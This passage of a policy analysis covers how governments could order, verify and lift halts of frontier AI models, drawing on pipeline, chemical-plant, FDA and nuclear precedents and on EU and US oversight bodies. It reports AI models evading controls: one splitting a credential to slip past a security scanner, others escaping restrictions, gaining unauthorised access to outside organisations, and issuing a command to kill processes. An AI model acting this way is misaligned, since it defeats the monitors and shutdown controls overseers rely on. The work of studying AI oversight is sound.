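| On-site inspection | Whether the machines match the records | Machines at sites that inspectors don't know about | Data-centre engineering and digital forensics |
| Audit | Who kept access, who approved exceptions and who received bills | Use that left no paperwork | Auditing, interviewing and knowledge of access controls |

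The easiest way to check a halt is to send requests to the model from outside the company, which officials could begin doing within minutes. But a company could offer the same model under a new name, so an inspector also needs to compare the fingerprint of the weights on the chips with that of the halted model. The inspector needs to run a few test questions as well, because even a slight alteration to the file would change its fingerprint.

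Inspectors can use telemetry to check a whole company quickly if the records are complete. At OpenAI, Control Room tracks every research job that requests output from a model, so an inspector would have one place to start. But the company controls those records, so an agency could ask for tamper-evident copies and compare them with network traffic and the chips' power use.

These independent records matter most when the model has evaded controls. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that split a login credential into two disguised pieces so that a security scanner would not block it, then rejoined them only when its program ran. Investigators who relied on that scanner's records could have missed what the model was doing.

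Random inspections are much better at catching large violations than small ones. Suppose a company with a huge number of servers secretly keeps the model on 1 percent of them. Inspectors who check 300 servers at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding it. If the model is on only one server in 10,000, they would have to check about 30,000 for the same chance. A company could not hide a service for millions of customers this way, but it might hide a few copies that its researchers use. Interviews and whistleblower protections would probably uncover those copies sooner than searching the servers would.

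CISA's investigators already examine computers after break-ins, so the agency has some of the forensic skills needed. Engineers who understand how a frontier developer loads and serves its models are scarcer, and CISA's hiring does not currently target them. The agency could borrow some from the national laboratories or a rival company, but a rival's engineers would see valuable secrets. It would do better to arrange access and confidentiality terms with each developer before an emergency.

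### The switch as a target

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that a mandatory shutdown switch would be a deliberate weakness that attackers could exploit. As banks, power grids and water systems come to rely on AI agents, someone who gained control of the switch could disrupt all of them at once. The article compares the Act to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in government access.

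The bill would require a company to be able to stop its own model when DHS orders it to, but would not give the government access of that kind. Operators of hosted models can already do this, as Anthropic showed in June without any such law. Bhargava also describes companies asking for similar switches in their contracts with AI suppliers. Removing the legal requirement would therefore leave most of the target in place.

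In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a flaw in the Clipper Chip that let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. This is also a different failure from the one the article suggests. The closer parallel for AI is a model or an employee getting round the switch.

The objection is partly right. A rule that demands faster shutdowns could lead companies to concentrate control and check less before using it. An attacker might then steal an administrator's password or forge an order from DHS. Companies can reduce the risk by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown, confirming any order through a known contact at CISA, and keeping the control system separate from the rest of their network. These precautions might add several minutes, which matters little when the decision itself takes hours. For stopping a single research job, a company may reasonably rely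 on one person or an automatic monitor.

CyberScoop's article also warns that foreign governments will avoid American agents that Washington can switch off. They have good reason to worry after June, because Washington has the legal power to order a shutdown. Published limits on when officials may use the switch would reassure them much more than a technical safeguard on it.

### When a model should come back

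The government has published no test for lifting a halt, but OpenAI's handling of its own models offers some guidance.

Earlier this year OpenAI paused internal access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. The model had got around restrictions on its environment, in one case spending an hour finding a way to post its results on a public website. OpenAI built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions. It then tested these safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

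Recreating the original failure is a good starting point for any restart, but this example shows the limits of letting a developer assess its own repair. One of the actions the developer rated as minor was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no harm because it timed out before running. An outside reviewer might have rated it as more serious.

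A small set of replays also cannot show that a behaviour has become rare. Testers would need about 300 runs with no misbehaviour to be 95 percent confident that a repaired model misbehaves in fewer than 1 percent of runs. They should also vary the situation, because a repair that works only on the original failure may not prevent a different one.

The evidence needed for a restart, and the safest way to begin one, depend on why the model stopped.

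| Reason for the halt | Evidence for a restart | A cautious first step |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | The technique and variations on it fail, even on hard tasks, while harmless requests still work | Return the model to vetted users |
| A model acting against instructions | Investigators know the cause, replays and new tests come back clean, and monitors catch planted failures | Run it without internet access |
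| A risk that someone will steal the weights | The developer has closed the way in and found no sign of a copy outside | Bring back a few closely watched servers |

Mythos 5 came back to vetted organisations first, which makes sense when the worry is misuse. Vetting customers does much less if the danger is the model's own behaviour, since a trustworthy hospital's agent could still ignore its instructions. If thieves already have the weights, keeping the developer's service offline does little to stop them.

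Some halted models should not be restarted. After the September escape, OpenAI said it would resume training and testing once it had confirmed its repairs and done more adversarial testing, but that it would start a fresh run rather than continue training the model involved. An agency needs the option to end work on a model too, because a developer that has spent heavily on a model will be tempted to keep repairing it.

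A written argument for the restart would make the decision easier to check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised, evidence-based arguments about the remaining risk. OpenAI admits that AI is hard to analyse as rigorously as aviation or nuclear power. Even so, a court or Congress would learn much more from a short safety case than from Lutnick's statement about Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

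Officials should also weigh the harm the halt is still causing when they make this decision. If a repair has removed most of the danger, they could let hospitals resume using the model under supervision while testing continues. An agent that picks up where it stopped could repeat a payment that a person made during the outage, so its owner should reconcile the records before restarting it.

### Pipeline orders after the Colonial attack

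DHS has given private companies technical orders before. Its Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, also oversees pipeline security. In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's business computers with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The company chose to shut its fuel pipeline for about five days as a precaution, and drivers in the south-eastern United States emptied many petrol stations. Much of the public harm came from the shutdown rather than directly from the locked files.

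Until then, TSA had relied on voluntary guidelines and had very few people to promote them. Its pipeline security branch shrank from 14 full-time positions in 2013 to one in 2014. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that limited staffing had kept them from reviewing more pipeline companies' security. GAO also found that TSA had no documented process for keeping its guidelines up to date.

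TSA issued its first mandatory directive within a month of the attack. It could act that fast because Congress had already authorised it to issue security directives without notice or public comment. GAO reported that a second directive, in July 2021, required certain operators to protect their systems against attack, write a response plan and review the design of their defences every year.

TSA then had to keep changing its orders. Operators complained that the detailed instructions did not suit their equipment, and in 2022 the agency rewrote them to specify results and let each company choose more of its own methods. TSA has issued, revised and extended five directives for pipelines and railways, according to GAO. It proposed a permanent rule only in November 2024, three and a half years after the attack.

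Planning for recovery was even slower. The federal plan for pipeline incidents dated from 2010, and TSA was still revising it in November 2024, according to ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog*. Under that plan, TSA coordinates information, and a Transportation Department agency coordinates federal work to restore a damaged pipeline.

This record suggests that an agency could issue an AI order quickly if Congress had created the power in advance. It also supports rules that set a required result, such as how quickly a model must stop, and let the company choose the method, because developers run their models in different ways and change them often. But TSA mostly told companies to improve their defences over weeks or months, so its directives are weak evidence that DHS could judge a disputed danger in a day or confirm that a model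 had stopped on thousands of servers. The slow work on the recovery plan is a closer parallel, since the AI Kill Switch Act covers restarting a model only briefly.

### The chemical-plant security programme

DHS's work with chemical plants is a better guide to inspections. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007, high-risk plants had to write security plans for DHS to approve. Inspectors then checked whether the plants had carried out those plans. CISA took over the programme when Congress created the agency in 2018.

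According to an internal memo in 2011, DHS had not approved a single plan and had hired people without the right skills. In 2013 GAO estimated that reviewing the roughly 3,120 waiting plans would take another seven to nine years, not counting later compliance inspections. DHS simplified its reviews, and by 2015 GAO expected it to finish the remaining 900 or so within a year. GAO also found that nearly half of the plants inspected for compliance had not done everything in their approved plans.

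There are far fewer frontier developers than chemical plants, so CISA would be unlikely to face thousands of AI shutdown plans. It could still fall behind, because a developer may change its systems many times while an official is reading a single plan. Physical safeguards at chemical plants, such as fences, change less often. CISA should therefore spend less time approving AI developers' documents and more time watching them use their shutdown switches in drills. The 2015 inspection results are also a good reason not to accept a developer's written confirmation alone.

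A 2014 law let DHS order a chemical plant to reduce or stop operations immediately if there was an imminent threat of death or serious injury from a security violation or a terrorist attack. DHS first had to consult the plant if practicable, and any closure had to follow safe shutdown procedures. Both requirements would suit an order to halt an AI model, particularly one affecting agents in the middle of important work.

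The legal authority for the programme expired on 28 July 2023, after the Senate failed to pass an extension that the House had approved. CISA could no longer require plants to follow their security plans or admit its inspectors, though the chemicals were just as dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act has no expiry date, so its powers would not lapse in the same way. But it provides no money for inspectors, so CISA could keep the power to order a halt without having anyone to check that the model had stopped.

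## Where to place the evaluator and the power to act

The Commerce Department already has a testing centre, CAISSI, and an office that can halt models, BIS. But the BIS chief's answers to Congress showed that neither had clear responsibility for connecting the evidence to the June order.

Rasser argues that creating an evaluator and creating the authority to act on its findings are separate problems, and that Congress has to solve both. Officials who lack that authority in an emergency will use whatever law is available, as they did in June, and nobody will be able to check the basis for their orders unless there is a credible evaluator. Congress could give both jobs to DHS, Commerce, the intelligence agencies or a new agency, or it could split them.

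### Whether the tester should also decide

Britain's AISI tests models but cannot halt them. It is part of the government's science and technology department, and developers give it access voluntarily. In December it found that both Astra models could break into Zero Energy, but the finding did not require any British official to act.

This arrangement has three advantages. A developer will probably share more with a tester that cannot take its product offline. Officials will also find it harder to shape findings to suit a decision. If one office does both jobs, an official who has promised the White House a shutdown can send the testers back until they find a reason for it, and outsiders may never hear about the earlier attempts. An official who wants to spare a company can likewise have the tests repeated until the model passes. The jobs also call for different knowledge, since an engineer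 who can show that a model breaks into networks has no special insight into whether a hospital can do without the model for a week.

An agency with the power to halt a model may ignore the evaluators who have the evidence. The American and British governments both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to an essay by Elly Rostoum for CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations. Commerce ordered the halt three days after launch, apparently without asking either team about Amazon's claim. Rostoum wants the administration to explain who decides that a threat is serious enough, on what quality of evidence and through what process. The reviews could not settle these questions because no one was required to use them.

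AI testers could be kept separate from the officials who can order a halt and still have influence, as crash investigators do in aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, but the Federal Aviation Administration, not the board, can ground an aircraft. However, the Transportation Secretary must answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days. An AI tester would need an answer within a day or two. Congress could require any official who orders a halt, or who declines to order one after the testers report an acute danger, to explain the decision in writing. The official could still overrule the testers.

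### The EU AI Office's powers

The European Union has put testing and enforcement in one institution. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* set out three steps:

1. The Commission can require a developer to supply documents and information.
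2. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. The Commission can demand access, including to source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work.
3. The Commission can request that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

These requests are backed by fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum would be more than €9 billion.

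The office may negotiate with a developer before the Commission requests any measures. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Officials could use this process to secure graduated measures, such as a promise to keep a model from certain customers. The US government has published nothing that would make Anthropic's June commitments binding.

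The third step is oddly worded, because it sets a looser test for the harshest measure than for a milder one. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting or recalling a model carries only the general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate", though a court might still expect an evaluation first. These articles also contain no fast procedure for an emergency.

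### How the EU has used them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models that pose systemic risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By 1 September it had sent them to more than 30 companies. The requests were a preliminary step that might lead to formal investigations (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

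The summer's escapes were harder cases: the Hugging Face breach, and tests in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Three campaign groups and their supporters urged EU leaders to proceed to evaluations, then to fines and removing models from the market.

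So by late November, the office's only known enforcement steps against these companies were to ask them questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared 12 weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, although the office had no enforcement powers for the first 12 days of that period. This pace was much slower than Washington's in June. It gives companies a better chance to answer, but it would be of little use if a model were already attacking hospitals.

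It is also uncertain whether the law covers the escapes. Lawyers cited by Constantin say the Act does not apply to testing because of its research exemption. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap, so an American agency with the AI Office's powers could face the same uncertainty.

The EU had trouble learning of the breach too. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that Europe had heard about it from a company blog post. The AI Office now has a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a developer's model.

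The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, gave those figures in a reply to a member of parliament, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure of 36, which may reflect a different date or a narrower definition. By either count, the unit is only slightly larger than CAISSI. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

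Legal power may have improved Europe's access to models. In the spring Anthropic turned down an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because it came at short notice. A Commission spokesman replied that the Commission would get access, if it needed it, once the AI Office's powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic offered ENISA access before then, perhaps partly because the deadline was approaching. ENISA is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Europe has strong legal powers, but The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that nobody has explained what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem.

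### Clinical holds at the Food and Drug Administration

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, compared a possible security review for new models to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s approval of drugs. The FDA's earlier review of requests to begin testing drugs in people is a closer match.

Before a clinical trial, a company sends the FDA its laboratory results, manufacturing details and trial plan. The trial can begin 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a trial or suspends one already under way. A backlog at the FDA therefore does not automatically block a company. Executive Order 14409 also gives officials up to 30 days with a new model, but no equivalent of the clinical hold.

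A clinical hold comes with procedures that would suit AI:

- Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA first tries to resolve the problem with the company.
- Officials can order a hold by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days.
- Once the company has answered all the FDA's concerns, officials have 30 days to reply.
- A partial hold can stop one part of a trial, such as the highest dose, and let the rest continue.
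- Patients normally stop taking the drug, but the FDA can let them continue if stopping would endanger them.

The FDA can impose a hold solely because a company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk. Rasser would put the burden of proof on the government throughout. The FDA's rule makes sense before a model is released, when a missing safety test could reasonably delay the launch. It makes much less sense once millions of people rely on the model, because an official could then halt it by asking a question that nobody can answer yet.

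Holds can also cover more than one company. In January 2003 the FDA learned that a second child in a French gene-therapy trial had developed a leukaemia-like illness. It suspended more than two dozen American trials that used a similar method to alter blood stem cells, and later let some resume case by case. If a jailbreak worked on several developers' models, an agency would need to act across all of those developers, but the June order named two models from one company.

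Once a drug is on sale, withdrawing its approval normally involves notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Only the Health Secretary, a member of the cabinet, can suspend approval immediately because of an "imminent hazard", and the law forbids delegating that power to the FDA. Joseph Califano used it in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood, and allowed about three months for patients to change treatment. The arrangement is a useful precedent for separating the expert's finding from the emergency order, but it also shows that a power can exist for decades and rarely suit the cases that arise.

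### Resident inspectors and fees at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in 1978 and has long kept at least two at each operating site. They work for the NRC, can go anywhere in the plant and generally stay at a site for no more than seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

Placing two residents at each of six leading AI developers would take only 12 people. They would need accounts on the company's systems more than desks in its offices, because its models run in many data centres. They would be most useful for seeing how the company uses its models internally. A resident reading logs at OpenAI in May might have found the agents' message board. Developers would object to a government employee reading their research, and a resident who left for a competitor would take valuable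 knowledge with them.

A regulator with inspectors on site can still miss a danger or fail to act on it. In autumn 2001 the NRC's staff suspected cracks in parts of the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The company objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. In March 2002 workers found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The resident inspectors had not noticed the damage. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had delayed the shutdown in large part to reduce its cost to the company.

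Regulators can legitimately consider cost when deciding whether to halt something, but at Davis-Besse it became mixed up with the technical judgement. An AI agency could guard against this by having its testers sign a finding on the danger before they see any estimate of the developer's losses. A different official could then weigh the danger against those losses.

The NRC also recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, through annual fees and hourly charges for reviews. The companies cannot refuse to pay, and taxpayers don't have to support a service that exists because of one industry. But Congress still approves the NRC's spending each year, so fees do not free it from politics. The NRC also spreads its fees over more than 90 reactors, but an AI agency would collect most of its fees from a handful of developers. Each would have a strong interest in arguing that the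 agency did too much. Rasser prefers money from Congress for this reason. A reasonable mixture would use taxes to pay permanent staff and charge developers by the hour when they want the agency to check a repair.

### The four possible homes compared

| | DHS | Commerce | Intelligence agencies | New agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Network defenders, few known model testers | CAISSI's small team | Many hackers, fewer specialists in other dangers | None, unless it absorbs CAISSI |
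| Access to secrets | Reports from infrastructure companies, some intelligence | Unreleased models, some classified work | Best on foreign threats | Depends on the law and on clearances |
| Legal power over developers | None specific to AI, unless the AI Kill Switch Act passes | Export controls, doubtful for hosted models | None to order a halt | Whatever Congress grants |
| Speed | Untested | Ordered a halt in about a day | Probably fast on hacking | Slow to set up |
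| Independence | Reports to a cabinet secretary | Reports to a cabinet secretary, and promotes industry | Low, and also uses the models | Potentially the highest |
| Trust | Works with many companies at risk | Testers know developers, but June alarmed allies | Lowest abroad | Has to be earned |

DHS has the best claim to judge how much disruption a halt would cause. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, works with hospitals, utilities and banks, and could warn them before a model went offline. CISA has done much less to show that it could evaluate the model itself. The power to shut down models might also damage the relationships that make CISA useful. A utility that relies on an AI agent may hesitate to report a strange incident if CISA could respond by shutting the agent down.

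The Commerce Department could act fastest by using what it already has, including CAISSI's testing agreements. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum penalty for defying an emergency order is 80 times as high, so the board's fines alone might not persuade a large developer to give up a popular model.

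Commerce's main problem is that it also exists to help American companies sell things. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its regulatory role to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In June, Commerce harmed a leading American exporter, so its two roles can produce erratic decisions as well as lenient ones.

### CAISSI's leadership and independence

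CAISSI shows how exposed a testing body inside a department can be. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the administration dismissed one director within days in April 2026 and that the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's head has also been acting director since then. The centre therefore had no permanent director while agencies were finishing the August framework for reviewing models.

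It has also stopped publishing reports on particular models and reportedly communicates informally with the White House, both of which add to the problem. Critics cited by ABC News fear that the White House could have findings altered or toned down to please AI companies. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but without published reports, outsiders would find it hard to tell.

Those who expect closeness to bring the centre prominence and money can reasonably argue that it would also bring influence. The centre had no visible part in the June decision. A director who took part in the White House talks might have asked someone to try Amazon's prompts on other models first.

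But the centre can have that seat without giving the White House control over its results. ABC News compares AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets safety standards. The agency's officials also serve the president, but anyone can look up how a car performed. CAISSI could brief the White House first on an urgent danger but still be required to publish an unclassified version of its findings by a fixed date. The law should also require the administration to give Congress its reasons for dismissing the director, and neither change would need a new agency.

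### The intelligence agencies

An intelligence agency may know things about a danger that no tester could discover. For example, a jailbreak is much more urgent if a foreign military is already using it, and the NSA is well placed to find that out. The NSA can also test a model's hacking ability against the real defences of sensitive networks, which a civilian centre would struggle to copy.

President Trump has moved the coordination of AI policy in this direction. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Another of its four leaders is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's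 senior research official, who called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" on social media, according to Rasser. Anthropic would have good reason to doubt that such a body would give it a fair hearing.

Secrecy is a more lasting problem. An intelligence agency can seldom show a company its evidence, and a company cannot fix a fault that nobody will describe to it. The NSA also has its own reasons to keep frontier models running. Rostoum writes that allies learned from the June order that access to American AI is a tool of foreign policy, and an order from an intelligence chief would strengthen that impression. American law has usually separated intelligence work from power over people in the United States. The CIA, for example, has no police or subpoena powers.

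The intelligence agencies should therefore supply evidence to whoever decides, and the NSA should test for hacking. They should not issue the order.

### Rasser's proposed agency

Rasser proposes that Congress create an independent AI security agency with the centre (which he calls CAISI) as its technical core. The agency would run the 72-hour emergency reviews, review models for 30 days before release, check developers' repairs, accredit outside evaluators and publish risk assessments. Congress would separately write a narrow emergency power that would require written decisions, strict time limits, measures proportionate to the danger and court review.

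Some people in AI safety think the centre is too politicised to become a regulator. Rasser agrees that it is today, and treats this as the reason for a new law. He expects critics of the agency to warn that industry will capture it, and replies that the risk is already worse when a decision depends on which chief executive has a cabinet secretary's phone number. That fairly describes June, but a permanent agency could be captured more quietly and for longer, so much depends on his safeguards.

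| Safeguard | Pressure it should resist | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms for leaders | Dismissal after an unwelcome finding | The president may dismiss them anyway |
| Mandatory unclassified findings | Officials burying a result | The decisive evidence may be secret |
| Conflict-of-interest and cooling-off rules | Favours to past or future employers | Recruitment becomes harder |
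| Several competing accredited evaluators | Dependence on one contractor | Developers will pick the gentlest if they can choose |
| Money from Congress instead of industry fees | Financial dependence on developers | Congress can cut the budget |
| GAO reviews and an expiry date unless Congress renews the agency | An agency that drifts without scrutiny | It could lapse, as the chemical-plant programme did |

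Fixed terms look weaker than they did a few years ago. NRC commissioners serve fixed terms, but President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, before Hanson's term ended. Mandatory findings are probably the strongest safeguard because they still help after a dismissal. Although a new director can stop future work, withdrawing a published result is difficult.

Rasser treats evaluation and authority as separate problems, but his agency would both carry out the emergency review and issue the temporary order. Outside evaluators would then validate the finding, and a court could review the result. This arrangement would be quick, and it would be clear who was to blame for a mistake. But the agency would be asking evaluators it had accredited to check an order it had already issued, and they might not want to embarrass it. Congress could reduce that risk by having someone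 outside the agency, such as a judge, choose the evaluator for each emergency.

He also hopes the agency would win back allies. These countries rely heavily on American models, and most of their testing bodies lack the access, computing power and security-cleared staff to review one fully. Rasser suggests starting with an existing network of ten governments that work on measuring and evaluating AI, and adding India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Members would first recognise one another's security evaluations, then agree common tests and only much later align their export controls. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows that the technical part is feasible. But Britain would still have no say over future American halts like the one that hurt its users in June.

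Developers may welcome a single review more than Rasser's opponents expect. He compares it to FedRAMP, a federal programme that checks a cloud service's security once so that many agencies can rely on the result. The 30-day review would also overlap with tests that companies already run before a release. However, a company that passed might treat the certificate as protection from a later halt, and the agency might hesitate to act against a model it had approved. These risks are another reason to let someone other than the agency make the final decision.

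A new agency would take time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and an AI agency would also have to find testers and get them security clearances. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to Uuk, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

In the meantime, Congress could get much of the benefit by splitting the work between existing bodies. CAISSI would test models, with a protected budget and a duty to publish, and the NSA would contribute classified evidence. The Homeland Security Secretary would issue any emergency order, because CISA knows most about the services a halt would disrupt. The Secretary could act within hours, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless CAISSI had found that the danger was real. Because a failed or unfinished test would end the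 order, the Secretary would also have a strong interest in CAISSI having enough staff.

### Resilience as a rival priority

A halt may not deserve this much attention. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI's effects on society will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast its capabilities improve. They think established institutions need serious reform. They also want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. On that view, officials would do better to help hospitals patch their software and keep operating during an attack than to perfect a way to halt one company's model.

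Open-weight models are the best argument for this order of priorities, because no agency can recall them, but a hospital with patched software is safer whichever model an attacker uses. Resilience also does not require anyone to judge correctly, within three days, whether a model is dangerous. But it works slowly and cannot stop an agent that is already breaking into other companies' systems, so someone must also be able to turn the agent off.

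Resilience also makes a mistaken halt less costly. Suppose better backups and faster patching halve both the cost of a halt and the possible harm. The threshold in the earlier illustration stays at 4 percent, but a wrong decision in either direction does half as much damage.

Resilience work and shutdown duties would compete for the same staff at CISA. Most of the agency's present work, such as helping utilities find and fix weaknesses, is resilience work, which makes a shutdown less necessary. The AI Kill Switch Act provides no money or posts, so CISA would have to take staff from that work to carry out its new shutdown duties. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that any collective action on AI has to include rebuilding the government's expertise.

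## Using outside auditors, research centres and the companies themselves

Rebuilding the government's own expertise would take years, and many of the people who can test a frontier model already work for developers, testing contractors or research centres. The government could use them for most of the work it lacks the staff to do, but it would still need its own experts to choose the tests, repeat some of them and notice what an assessor has left out. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had too few such experts when it let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and it missed a flaw that contributed to two crashes.

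CAISSI already gets some expertise from outside. In October 2026 Scale AI, a data and testing company, published DualChem, a test of how models handle chemistry questions that have both useful and harmful applications. CAISSI chose the subject and Scale assembled 600 questions with experts' help, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered a question even when they recognised it as risky. CAISSI benefited from this work, since none of the new posts it has requested is for a chemist. But the test appeared 20 months after the two bodies announced their partnership, so an agency would have to set up such arrangements long before an emergency.

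Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the decisions. The government should also control the test questions, because the results would be meaningless if a developer had trained its model on them. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. There is no evidence that Meta has seen the questions, but CAISI would be unwise to judge a Meta model with a test that only Scale could check.

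### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, though *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes a description of it as "morally binding". The accord has four layers: internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

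The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published these:

- **By 31 December**, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- **By 31 January**, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

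Each company therefore chooses, and presumably pays, its own auditor. The December commitments set no rules on what the auditor may see, whether anyone outside the company reads the findings or what happens if the findings are bad. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that they also set no deadline for the auditors to finish. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) fairly sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

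The auditors will also arrive a month before the minimum standards. They could spend that month learning a company's systems, but afterwards they may be checking it against rules it wrote itself. The White House wants the controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. That wording fits the breach of Hugging Face much better than the Fable 5 jailbreak, in which the model stayed within the systems it was meant to use.

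Even so, a good auditor could find serious faults. When an OpenAI model bypassed its internet restrictions in September, the company's automatic shutdown failed. An auditor who had insisted on a shutdown drill might have found the fault beforehand. The Accord may also have a little more legal force than its critics suggest, because the FTC could treat a company's false public claim about an audit as deceptive. But an agency considering a halt would learn the auditor's findings only if the company chose to share them.

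### Auditors and verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make outside checks compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July as H.R. 9925, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise that threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing.

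Under the bill, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own published safety rules. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the rules and safeguards were good enough. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies would need a verifier.

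A verifier's work would go like this:

1. It applies to the Under Secretary for a licence, setting out its tests and methods and showing that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer hires it and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records, including those on models that only the developer uses.
3. At least every six months, it sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
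4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that is enough.
5. If the verifier later decides that an earlier clean finding no longer holds, it has seven days to report again.
6. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

Simultaneous delivery is probably the best feature, because a developer cannot negotiate a softer report before officials see it. The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings and revoke its licence if models it had approved proved unsafe.

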